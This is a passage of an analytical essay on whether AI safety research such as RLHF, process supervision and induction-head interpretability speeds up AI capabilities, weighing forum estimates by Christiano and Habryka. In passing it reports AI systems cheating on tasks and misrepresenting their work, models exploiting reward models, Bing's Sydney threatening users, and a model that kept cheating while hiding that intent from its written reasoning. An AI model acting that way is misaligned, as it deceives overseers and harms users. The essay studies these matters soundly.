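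The widening gap in capability can still matter between competitors. If progress becomes ten times faster, a company five days ahead of its rival will have as large a lead in capability as a company 50 days ahead has now. Ord warns that this would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

### When it shrinks

The simple model leaves out the fact that researchers can't make the same discovery twice. In the same comment thread, someone from the research group AI Impacts suggested thinking of advances as drawn from a pool without replacement. If a paper makes an advance early, the field has one fewer left to find later.

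Suppose another team would have found the 5% technique 90 days after the paper. From day 90, the frontier has the same techniques with or without the paper, and if nothing else has changed, the 4.6-day head start is gone. The paper makes the first dangerous system arrive sooner only if that system arrives during those 90 days.

A head start can also shrink when nobody else would have found the technique. This happens if money, people and chips for research increase on a schedule that the paper doesn't affect. Chan and colleagues use a standard economic model of research:

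d*A*/d*t* = *A*¹⁻ᵝ × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives β = 1.01, so the first term hardly changes as *A* rises. A given amount of effort therefore adds about the same amount to *A* whether *A* is low or high.

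Now suppose a paper raises *A* from 100 to 105, and that without the paper, a growing research effort would have raised *A* to 1,000 a year later. With the paper, *A* reaches about 1,005. The advantage has fallen from 5% to 0.5%. The head start has fallen from 4.6 days to about half a day, because the paper saved a fixed amount of work and a bigger field can do that work in less time.

Waiting for computing power can eliminate a head start in software. If a dangerous system needs a data centre that opens in June, and the software would have been ready in April, finishing the software five days sooner doesn't make the system arrive any earlier.

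### When it grows

The head start grows only if the paper speeds up later progress by more than the same level of capability normally would. If investors respond only to how good AI systems are, they respond 4.6 days earlier and the head start stays the same.

But suppose the paper impresses investors enough that training computation grows 5.05-fold a year instead of 5-fold. The frontier would then gain another 0.9 days each year, and after three years a head start of 4.6 days would grow to 7.4 days.

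In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made a rough guess that raising total AI investment by 2–5% could bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

A safety technique could have a similar effect by making AI better at AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so people have to intervene. A training method that prevented this would make the systems safer, and it would also let companies leave them to run more experiments alone. If better software improves AI tenfold each year and more computation improves it fivefold, a method that made software research 1% faster would move the frontier ahead by about two days for every year that frontier developers would otherwise have lacked it.

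### Which case is closest now

In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), estimated how close AI is to speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or computation. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

*r* × *u* × 6.5 > 1

The return to research, *r*, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Assuming that both triple each year, *r* is 1. The second factor, *u*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last factor converts better algorithms into index points. Acceleration would therefore sustain itself if each point made research more than about 15% more productive (*u* above about 0.15).

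Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Since 1.09 to the power 16 is about 4, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%.

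They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A faster workforce also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the staff would be enough to double it.

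The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But the Llama models discussed earlier gained only 2.8 index points per doubling of computation, and using that figure instead of the 4.5 that Cunningham and colleagues assume would raise the threshold to 25%.

If their central estimate is right, progress still depends heavily on growing inputs. Staff at frontier companies increased two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. The case where a head start shrinks is therefore probably the closest to the present. But some of the money for those people and chips comes from the success of earlier AI systems, so a head start should shrink more slowly than in the example where none of the research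 effort depends on that success.

This may soon change as AI does more of the research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

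Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9. After full automation, any value above 1 would make progress accelerate if nothing else held it back, but two of the three 90% intervals also include values below 1.

A shortage of chips could hold back a software-driven intelligence explosion. Research needs both ideas and computation for experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such an explosion requires researchers' labour to substitute well enough for that computation. If it doesn't, millions of automated researchers could be left waiting for chips, and head starts would continue to shrink.

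If automated research overcomes these limits, the pace of progress will increasingly depend on AI's own capability. Head starts would then tend to last, but they still wouldn't grow unless a technique helped AI research more than an ordinary gain in capability does.

### Why a faster field makes each gain worth fewer days

The faster a field progresses, the sooner others in it can match a given improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024.

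Anthropic's own calculations suggest a further change in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the company's trend rose from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8 if the trend is split at Claude Opus 4.5. A point would then represent 13 days of progress instead of 24. The change depends heavily on Mythos Preview, which may have scored so well because it was unusually large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* acknowledges that the faster pace could be temporary.

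If automation made progress ten times faster, a new 5% gain would give a head start of 11 hours instead of 4.6 days. An older head start could shrink or last, depending on what caused the speed-up. If outside money doubled the pace of the whole field on a fixed date, a 4.6-day lead would shrink to 2.3 days. If better AI systems caused the speed-up, the paper would make it begin 4.6 days earlier, so the lead would stay at 4.6 days.

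Each lost hour might also matter more in a faster field, because AI systems doing safety research could get ten times as much done in an hour. But a vaccine factory wouldn't necessarily run any faster, so for defences of that kind a lost hour may matter no more than it does now.

### A thousand small papers

Conjecture also argued that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher dismissed their own. Suppose the safety field publishes a thousand papers over four years, and each describes a technique that makes frontier training 1% more efficient. As in the earlier example, each technique has a 20% chance of being new to the frontier and, if it is new, a 50% chance of being adopted there.

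At the fastest growth rate, the expected acceleration is 2.2 hours per paper. If every head start lasts, a thousand papers total about 93 days. So Conjecture is right that effects too small to notice can add up to a substantial one.

If others would have found each technique within six months, the total is much lower. At any time, only the most recent 125 papers would still give the frontier an advantage, and together they would put it about 12 days ahead. Publishing at the same rate for another ten years wouldn't increase this lead, because each new head start would only replace one that had ended.

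The same papers also advance safety. One reply to *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* compares the two effects by multiplying three numbers:

- *A* is the number of safety researchers relative to all AI researchers, which the reply puts at 1–10%.
- *B* is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities, relative to working on them directly. The guess is 10%.
- *C* is the harm from bringing AI forward by a month, relative to the benefit of a month's extra safety progress. The guess is 10.

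The product is 1–10%, so the side effects cancel only a small part of the benefit. The commenter thinks the main disagreement is about *B*. Many people in the safety community seem to put *B* closer to 100%, or even 1,000% for good alignment work. If *B* were 100%, the side effects would cancel 10–100% of the benefit.

We can use the same value of *C* for the thousand papers. If they are the field's entire output, they provide four years of safety progress. Losing 93 days offsets about 30 months of that progress, or 64% of the benefit, while losing 12 days offsets about 8%.

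The 93-day total is probably too high because techniques overlap. If they overlap as much as the Transformer refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the total would be 21 to 73 days, and the harm would be 15% to 50% of the benefit. But if the average gain were 2% instead of 1%, all these estimates of harm would roughly double. The harm would then exceed the benefit if the head start lasted and the techniques didn't overlap.

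Adding up many papers therefore doesn't settle the matter in Conjecture's favour, because if a thousand researchers make the same choice, the safety benefits multiply along with the side effects. Conjecture's argument answers someone who ignores a side effect because it is tiny, but not someone who weighs it against an equally tiny benefit.

Like the share argument, the comparison justifies only papers that improve safety. The reply's author suspects that what many critics really doubt is whether the papers improve safety, and says these critics should argue about that directly.

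Avoiding side effects also limits safety research. The commenter expects that if safety researchers gave up 30% of possible topics, they would lose more than 30% of their output, because more people would crowd into the remaining topics.

### Holding a technique back

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano gave another reason to doubt that slowing down helps much. He argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang of abilities that existing AI systems could have but that nobody has yet drawn out. People would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

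He made a similar argument about spending. If companies delay large training runs, they can later scale up faster from a lower starting point. He would prefer that the first AI systems able to transform society cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion.

The argument depends on when safety researchers do their most useful work. Christiano expected most of it to happen when they could study systems close to being dangerous, for example by observing real deception. In reply to Conjecture, he gave an illustration in which making AI look better a year sooner brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers also take time. The world loses a year now but gains half a year later, when AI is close to being dangerous. If that later time is twice as valuable, the loss and gain cancel out.

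Christiano's argument requires the head start to shrink. If a year gained now stayed a full year, later progress wouldn't slow to offset it. A person from AI Impacts thought Christiano was probably right, but mentioned unpublished work on AI and other technologies in which large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. That work used limited data and wasn't statistically rigorous.

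Conjecture rejected the distinction between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Drawing more out of an existing model makes AI more capable sooner, and nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which model. A technique that is harmless in one model might be dangerous in the next, and companies that already knew about it would build it into the next model from the start.

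Another commenter accepted that closing an overhang could help, but only if somebody would almost certainly close it eventually, and if closing it early didn't attract money or lead to further discoveries. Christiano thought RLHF and chain-of-thought prompting easily met the first condition, because companies can adopt such techniques quickly once they want them. The second condition is harder to meet, because impressive models attract investors.

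Christiano and Conjecture disagreed less than this exchange suggests. Christiano thought faster progress had probably become harmful overall around the time of GPT-3, and Conjecture put the change at about GPT-2. Christiano claimed only that the overhang recovered most of the time lost, and by 2023 he thought further acceleration was probably bad.

His argument is weaker for a paper published now. Researchers can already study models that cheat and conceal things, so time today is closer in value to the later time he wanted to save. But automated research makes an abrupt catch-up a more serious danger. If safety researchers withhold ten useful techniques until companies have millions of automated researchers, they might find all ten within a few weeks.

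## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the estimates of its effect

RLHF began as a safety project and became a standard part of training commercial chatbots. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work, guesses that his part in it made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. Oliver Habryka, who runs the team behind the forum LessWrong, guesses that ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, made powerful AI arrive two to four months sooner. The two guesses are not directly comparable because one is about Christiano's work and the other is about ChatGPT. Both men made them before companies used reinforcement learning to build reasoning models.

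### From video games to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Somebody has to define the reward, which is hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a robot with a badly chosen reward can score well without doing what anyone wanted. The paper linked this to the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives, and proposed learning the reward from people's judgments.

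Their systems played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A contractor watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. A neural network called a reward model then learned to give every moment of a clip a number *r*, so that the totals predicted the contractor's choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ*r*₁) / (exp(Σ*r*₁) + exp(Σ*r*₂))

The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts who will win. The system trained to maximise the predicted reward while contractors compared more clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

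Christiano and colleagues took the basic approach from papers published in 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical.

He wanted to move on to language quickly, but a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018. The following year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2. They also penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which gave the reward

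*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

Here *x* is the text the model receives, *y* is the text it writes, and *r* is the reward model's score. π is the probability that the model in training gives to *y*, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it. A larger β keeps the two models closer. Without the penalty, the model can drift into incoherent text that still scores well.

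In 2020 the team turned to summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Christiano thought the method now looked ready for products, and some of the team began applying it there. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

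OpenAI published a good deal of this work. It released code and some of the human ratings in 2019, and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons in 2020. In early 2022 it described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed written instructions. ChatGPT came out that November. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, but collected the data slightly differently. The new data included conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant.

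### A small model that people preferred to a large one

The best-known evidence that RLHF improves language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). They further trained GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three stages, with help from about 40 contractors.

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers.
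2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The model from the first stage then practised on 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors then compared responses to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. They preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

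This would be a very large capability gain if preference measured capability. OpenAI trained the different sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 135 times as much compute to train. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, a 135-fold gain would equal almost two years of frontier progress.

But the small model hadn't become as capable as the large one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested models on removing offensive words from a sentence. InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Even the largest InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, scoring 35.6%.

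Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the last stage of training. Most InstructGPT models gave truthful answers more often than GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose outputs people had preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

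People preferred InstructGPT largely because it did what they asked. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and it often treated an instruction as the start of a list. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 could often do a task if the user wrote the prompt carefully, and this narrowed the gap. At the largest model size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time.

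Raters also have habits that a model can learn to exploit. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, it became what they called a "smart copier", copying whole sentences from the text. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copying is an easy way to be accurate. Stiennon and colleagues found that longer summaries explained about a third of the gap between their RLHF and imitation models at 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

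Some of what raters liked was a real improvement. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

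RLHF gave OpenAI a cheap way to make an existing model much more useful. A more useful model attracts customers and investors, and most of the argument about RLHF's effect on the frontier is about the effects of their money.

### What the estimates measure

The numbers in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and its comments are easy to confuse because each is a number of days or weeks by which powerful AI will arrive sooner.

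| Who | Cause | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT, including its effect on competition | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano got the first figure by guessing that he had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" over those years. Four years is 1,461 days, and 0.3% of that is about 4.4 days. He said there was room for debate in either direction.

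He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who accelerated AI most in that period, though not among the top 10. If he had been an average contributor among 300,000, his share of four years' progress would have been about seven minutes. Fewer people worked on AI then, but 4.4 days is still hundreds of times an equal share. His defence of safety research relies on it being a small part of the field, but he evidently doesn't think contributions to AI progress are spread evenly across the field.

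This first guess excludes most of what happened after he left, including InstructGPT. It covers his work on training language models in general, which he considered a stronger argument against safety researchers' influence than RLHF was.

The other two guesses are about a product, ChatGPT, which had a free website, a chat format and a better underlying model than GPT-3, as well as RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share of his estimate at least four to eight weeks. Someone deciding whether to publish needs to know how much later powerful AI would have arrived if OpenAI had done the same research and kept it secret, but neither man estimated this.

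### How $10 billion became weeks

Habryka first suggested that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, which Christiano thought was far too high. In a rough derivation, Habryka then guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion and could easily have been about 50% higher or lower. He thought products explained about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. To be worth $10 billion, ChatGPT had to account for 8–20% of that half, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

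Christiano objected that this way of assigning credit would add up to far more than the whole, since OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, GPT-3 and the Transformer all had large effects on investment too. Someone in the thread defended Habryka by pointing out that effects can push in opposite directions, and that their squares add up rather than the effects themselves. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, the typical total swing is only $100 billion. Many events can therefore each have a $10 billion effect.

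Christiano had also been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Once he saw Habryka's total, he was happy to accept that ChatGPT had increased it by 2–5%, so they roughly agreed about the money. They still disagreed about how much time the increase would save, which Christiano thought might be one or two weeks.

Habryka thought the money that followed ChatGPT was aimed more directly at very powerful AI than most AI spending, and guessed that each dollar did three to five times as much to speed it up. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka raised this to 8–16 weeks to account for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and an expectation that the new investment would attract further investment.

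The multiplier therefore accounts for most of the gap and is the least certain number in the calculation. Habryka said he had guessed, more or less at random, that work on AI applications speeds up powerful AI a tenth as much per dollar as direct research does.

The total is uncertain too. Another commenter calculated that $50 billion would pay for roughly 55,000 people and their equipment at a single technology company. The commenter doubted that the largest companies could expand so fast, and suggested $50 billion for all of them together. If ChatGPT still brought in $10 billion, a smaller total would make its share larger.

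In February 2023, after analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

### If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT

Christiano thought a dollar figure was the wrong measure. In his view, people had badly underestimated language models, and ChatGPT corrected the mistake a little early. He expected that GPT-4 would have corrected it otherwise. If so, the better measure is how much sooner the investment came because of ChatGPT.

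OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect by itself, ChatGPT advanced the boom by at most 15 weeks. Powerful AI would probably arrive earlier by less than that, since in Christiano's illustration for Conjecture, excitement that came a year earlier brought dangerous AI only half a year closer. Applying the same ratio to 15 weeks gives about seven weeks, which is above Christiano's range and just below Habryka's.

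The cap fails if GPT-4 would have had less impact without ChatGPT. Many people first used GPT-4 inside ChatGPT, and a model available only to developers might have attracted less attention. Google might also have responded more slowly without a popular rival product. But anyone who accepts that GPT-4 would have started the boom in March 2023 has to reject Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks, because it is longer than the whole delay. Even his lower figure of 8 weeks requires more than half of the delay in the boom to become a delay in powerful AI.

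### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

Habryka initially described RLHF as approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was wrong, because OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a model from its newer GPT-3.5 series. Jan Leike, who took over the RLHF team when Christiano left, later said that ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, and that similar models had been available to developers for almost a year.

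Two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to developers allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good responses and trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning with a reward model. It released text-davinci-003 a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same success as ChatGPT.

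One user in the thread, who worked with the models most days, found that the big improvement came with text-davinci-002 and was less sure about the next step. Another had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out.

The comparison also understates what human feedback contributed, because text-davinci-002 was also trained with it. According to commenters, its training examples included model outputs that people had rated highly. The two models therefore differ in how OpenAI used people's ratings, and the modest gap between them suggests that a simpler method could have replaced the reinforcement learning. The gap is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would have managed without ratings.

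Ouyang and colleagues found a larger difference in OpenAI's own experiment. At 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred the finished InstructGPT 73% of the time over a version trained only to imitate human-written responses. This supports Habryka's view, though a model trained to please raters will tend to do well when raters judge it.

Microsoft then seemed to provide a natural experiment when it added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users and declared its love for them. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, suggested that Microsoft had rushed out an advanced OpenAI model without RLHF. The blogger Willison wrote in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* that this fit some of his own suspicions, but he called it speculation.

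Habryka took Sydney as evidence that the best alternative to RLHF produced an "economically unviable" chatbot. He offered to bet that Microsoft couldn't fix it with more imitation training alone.

Other sources supported part of Branwen's account. Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. But the journalist Charles Duhigg, drawing on sources at Microsoft, later wrote that the company did use RLHF before the release. Branwen thought Duhigg's sources might have mixed up the order of events.

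Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it may have misbehaved because Microsoft did the other training badly. One commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, although neither had used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web and read about its own misbehaviour, which may have made it stranger. Microsoft kept the product available after limiting the length of conversations.

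Another commenter suggested that RLHF helps only modestly in producing good answers and much more in preventing terrible ones. This would reconcile most of the evidence, because Christiano was comparing the models in ordinary use, where they looked similar, while Habryka was thinking about what a large company would dare to release.

### Whether others would have developed it

Christiano has always thought that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. Habryka replied that by the time of ChatGPT, no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. ChatGPT came out nearly two and a half years after GPT-3, rather than the year and a half he gave, and the longer gap makes his point stronger.

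He overlooked DeepMind, which had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But Sparrow isn't independent evidence either, because Irving had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI and helped lead the project. DeepMind researchers had also helped write the 2017 paper.

A team outside OpenAI worked on the same idea independently. Ziegler and colleagues mention that, at the same time, Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from human ratings of summaries and used it in reinforcement learning. Böhm's team used about 2,500 rated summaries. The rediscovery time for RLHF on language models was therefore close to zero, if rediscovery only means that another team publishes the method.

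Companies took much longer to use RLHF. OpenAI's papers, code and data had been public for years, and most of its rivals did little with them. This suggests that publication helped rivals less than critics feared, at least until ChatGPT showed how valuable the technique could be. The absence of RLHF elsewhere is also poor evidence that nobody else could have invented it, because other companies could read about it and still didn't think it worth the trouble.

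Christiano believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning who had switched to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have used RLHF or something equally good in any case. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial AI.

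One commenter objected that if others would have done Christiano's work on RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come without him too. Christiano replied that doing the work sooner, and in a different way, still matters, because an earlier start on RLHF meant an earlier start on the harder problems that follow it.

He conceded that the early start had helped less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3, and he had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones it turned out to need. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models. He considered this the best argument that his work had little impact.

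### What reasoning models took from RLHF

In the estimates from 2023, RLHF is mainly a way to make models more useful, and so more profitable. Christiano wrote that RLHF didn't seem to increase the kinds of capability most relevant to risk. One commenter in the thread expected the reinforcement learning part to make little difference until people put it to wilder uses.

Since OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, reinforcement learning has become one of the main ways to improve frontier models at mathematics, programming and work as agents. If RLHF helped companies build reasoning models sooner, the estimates left out what may be its largest effect.

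These models partly solved a problem that OpenAI had described when it announced ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that there was "no source of truth" during reinforcement learning, so the model could learn to write wrong answers that sounded plausible. But a computer can check the result when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has to pass tests. A company can then reward correct answers directly and train for much longer without the model learning to exploit a rater's habits.

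According to DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, the company first trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers and use of the right format. This training used no human-written demonstrations or learned reward model. R1-Zero's success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The finished R1 did use reward models for human preferences, but mostly near the end of training, to make it more helpful and less harmful.

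DeepSeek thus dropped the human feedback for the stage that taught its model to reason. Much of what it kept was also older than RLHF or came from elsewhere:

- Its training algorithm, GRPO, is a modified version of PPO, which OpenAI had introduced in 2017 for general use in reinforcement learning. InstructGPT used PPO, but the 2017 experiments on human preferences used other algorithms.
- GRPO keeps a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. Ziegler and colleagues had used such a penalty, but they took the idea from work by Jaques and colleagues in 2017.
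- Researchers had already used automatic rewards with language. Ziegler and colleagues cite papers from 2015 and 2016 that trained translation systems on a computer-calculated score.

RLHF gave AI companies practical experience with reinforcement learning on large pretrained language models. According to Christiano, the first RLHF project on language needed significant new infrastructure. By 2022, OpenAI also had staff who had made the method work at the scale of GPT-3 and knew how it went wrong. Other companies built similar teams after ChatGPT. A company that had only trained models to imitate text would probably have needed longer to build o1.

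Nobody has measured how much longer reasoning models would have taken without RLHF, but we can estimate the effect of a delay. Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without them. If reasoning models caused the difference, getting them a month sooner would add two-thirds of a point, or about 17 days of progress at the faster rate. If RLHF brought them forward by a month, its effect would therefore be about four times the 4.4 days Christiano estimated for his own work.

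The effect may not have been so large, because the faster trend had other possible causes, including more computation and better data. Companies also had an obvious motive to try reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, whether or not they had used RLHF. If they had started later but caught up quickly, most of the 17 days would have disappeared.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka seems to have published a new estimate that takes reasoning models into account. Christiano did add a note with his "few days" figure long after his original post, because readers had interpreted the post so differently. He still thought people overestimated how much RLHF changed models' behaviour compared with the training they would otherwise have received. But the note responds to an essay from 2023, its arithmetic covers only progress in 2017–2020, and it does not estimate how much the work contributed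 to methods that companies developed years later.

### Process supervision

In May 2023, OpenAI announced a record result in mathematics, which it also presented as good for safety. The result came from process supervision, in which a reward model learns to predict people's judgments of each step in a solution. This method looked like a more direct path to better reasoning than RLHF, which had lowered some test scores, so someone worried about capability side effects could reasonably have considered it more dangerous.

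But DeepSeek's R1 report lists process supervision among the attempts that did not work well, and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since AI judges were unreliable and human judges couldn't label enough data. Finally, the model learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model took more resources and complicated the process.

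The two companies' results are compatible. In its main experiment, OpenAI had a model write many solutions to each problem and used the step-by-step judgments to choose the best one. DeepSeek agreed that such a reward model can help rank finished answers, but it was trying to use one in large-scale reinforcement learning, where the model being trained has far more opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes. An earlier DeepSeek paper had found a small advantage from rewarding individual steps when training a small model, but the advantage evidently didn't carry over to the larger project.

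DeepSeek's failure with process supervision doesn't prove that other companies failed too, and OpenAI may have found an unpublished use for the technique. Still, the most detailed public account of a reasoning model suggests that rewarding final answers was enough. If frontier developers reached the same conclusion, publishing process supervision probably had only a small side effect, despite the record.

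The safety benefit now looks less certain as well. OpenAI had hoped that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning would teach it to reason in ways people endorse. In March 2025, its researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it sometimes kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They advised developers against strongly rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning, because people may need it to notice misbehaviour.

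## Induction heads and the model architectures they inspired

Interpretability researchers mostly study existing models, so their work has less obvious commercial value than RLHF. The best-documented capability side effect of interpretability research began in 2022, when Anthropic described a mechanism that language models use to copy patterns. Other researchers used tests related to that mechanism to design more efficient alternatives to attention. By 2026, some of the strongest open-weight models contained layers of this general kind. It is much harder to establish how much Anthropic's paper contributed to this.

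### What an induction head does

A layer of attention contains several *attention heads*, each of which retrieves its own kind of information from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a pair of heads in different layers that work together. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word.

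1. One head has already copied information about each word onto the word after it. The word "sat" therefore carries a record that "cat" came before it.
2. When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head looks for a word with that record. It finds "sat" and makes the model more likely to write "sat" again.

The *induction head* does the searching and copying. It follows a general rule, so it also works on random tokens the model has never seen together.

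Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar words and not just identical ones, produce most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use what it has just read without further training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply.

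*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. Some models were also altered so that each position carried information about the previous token, which made induction heads easier to form. In-context learning then improved earlier too. For large models, the paper offers only correlational evidence. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), finds that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, though the principle is the same.

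Anthropic did this work for safety. Olsson and colleagues hoped that understanding a model's internal mechanisms would let people anticipate problems in more powerful models, and they worried that dangerous abilities might also appear abruptly during training.

### Why attention gets expensive

Attention compares each token with every token before it. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons, and a text of 2,000 tokens about two million. The model must also keep information about every earlier token in memory while it writes. These computation and memory requirements matter for an AI agent, whose record of a long task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

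A *state space model* avoids them by keeping a summary of fixed size, the state, and updating it at each token:

*x*ₜ = *A* *x*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *u*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C* *x*ₜ + *D* *u*ₜ

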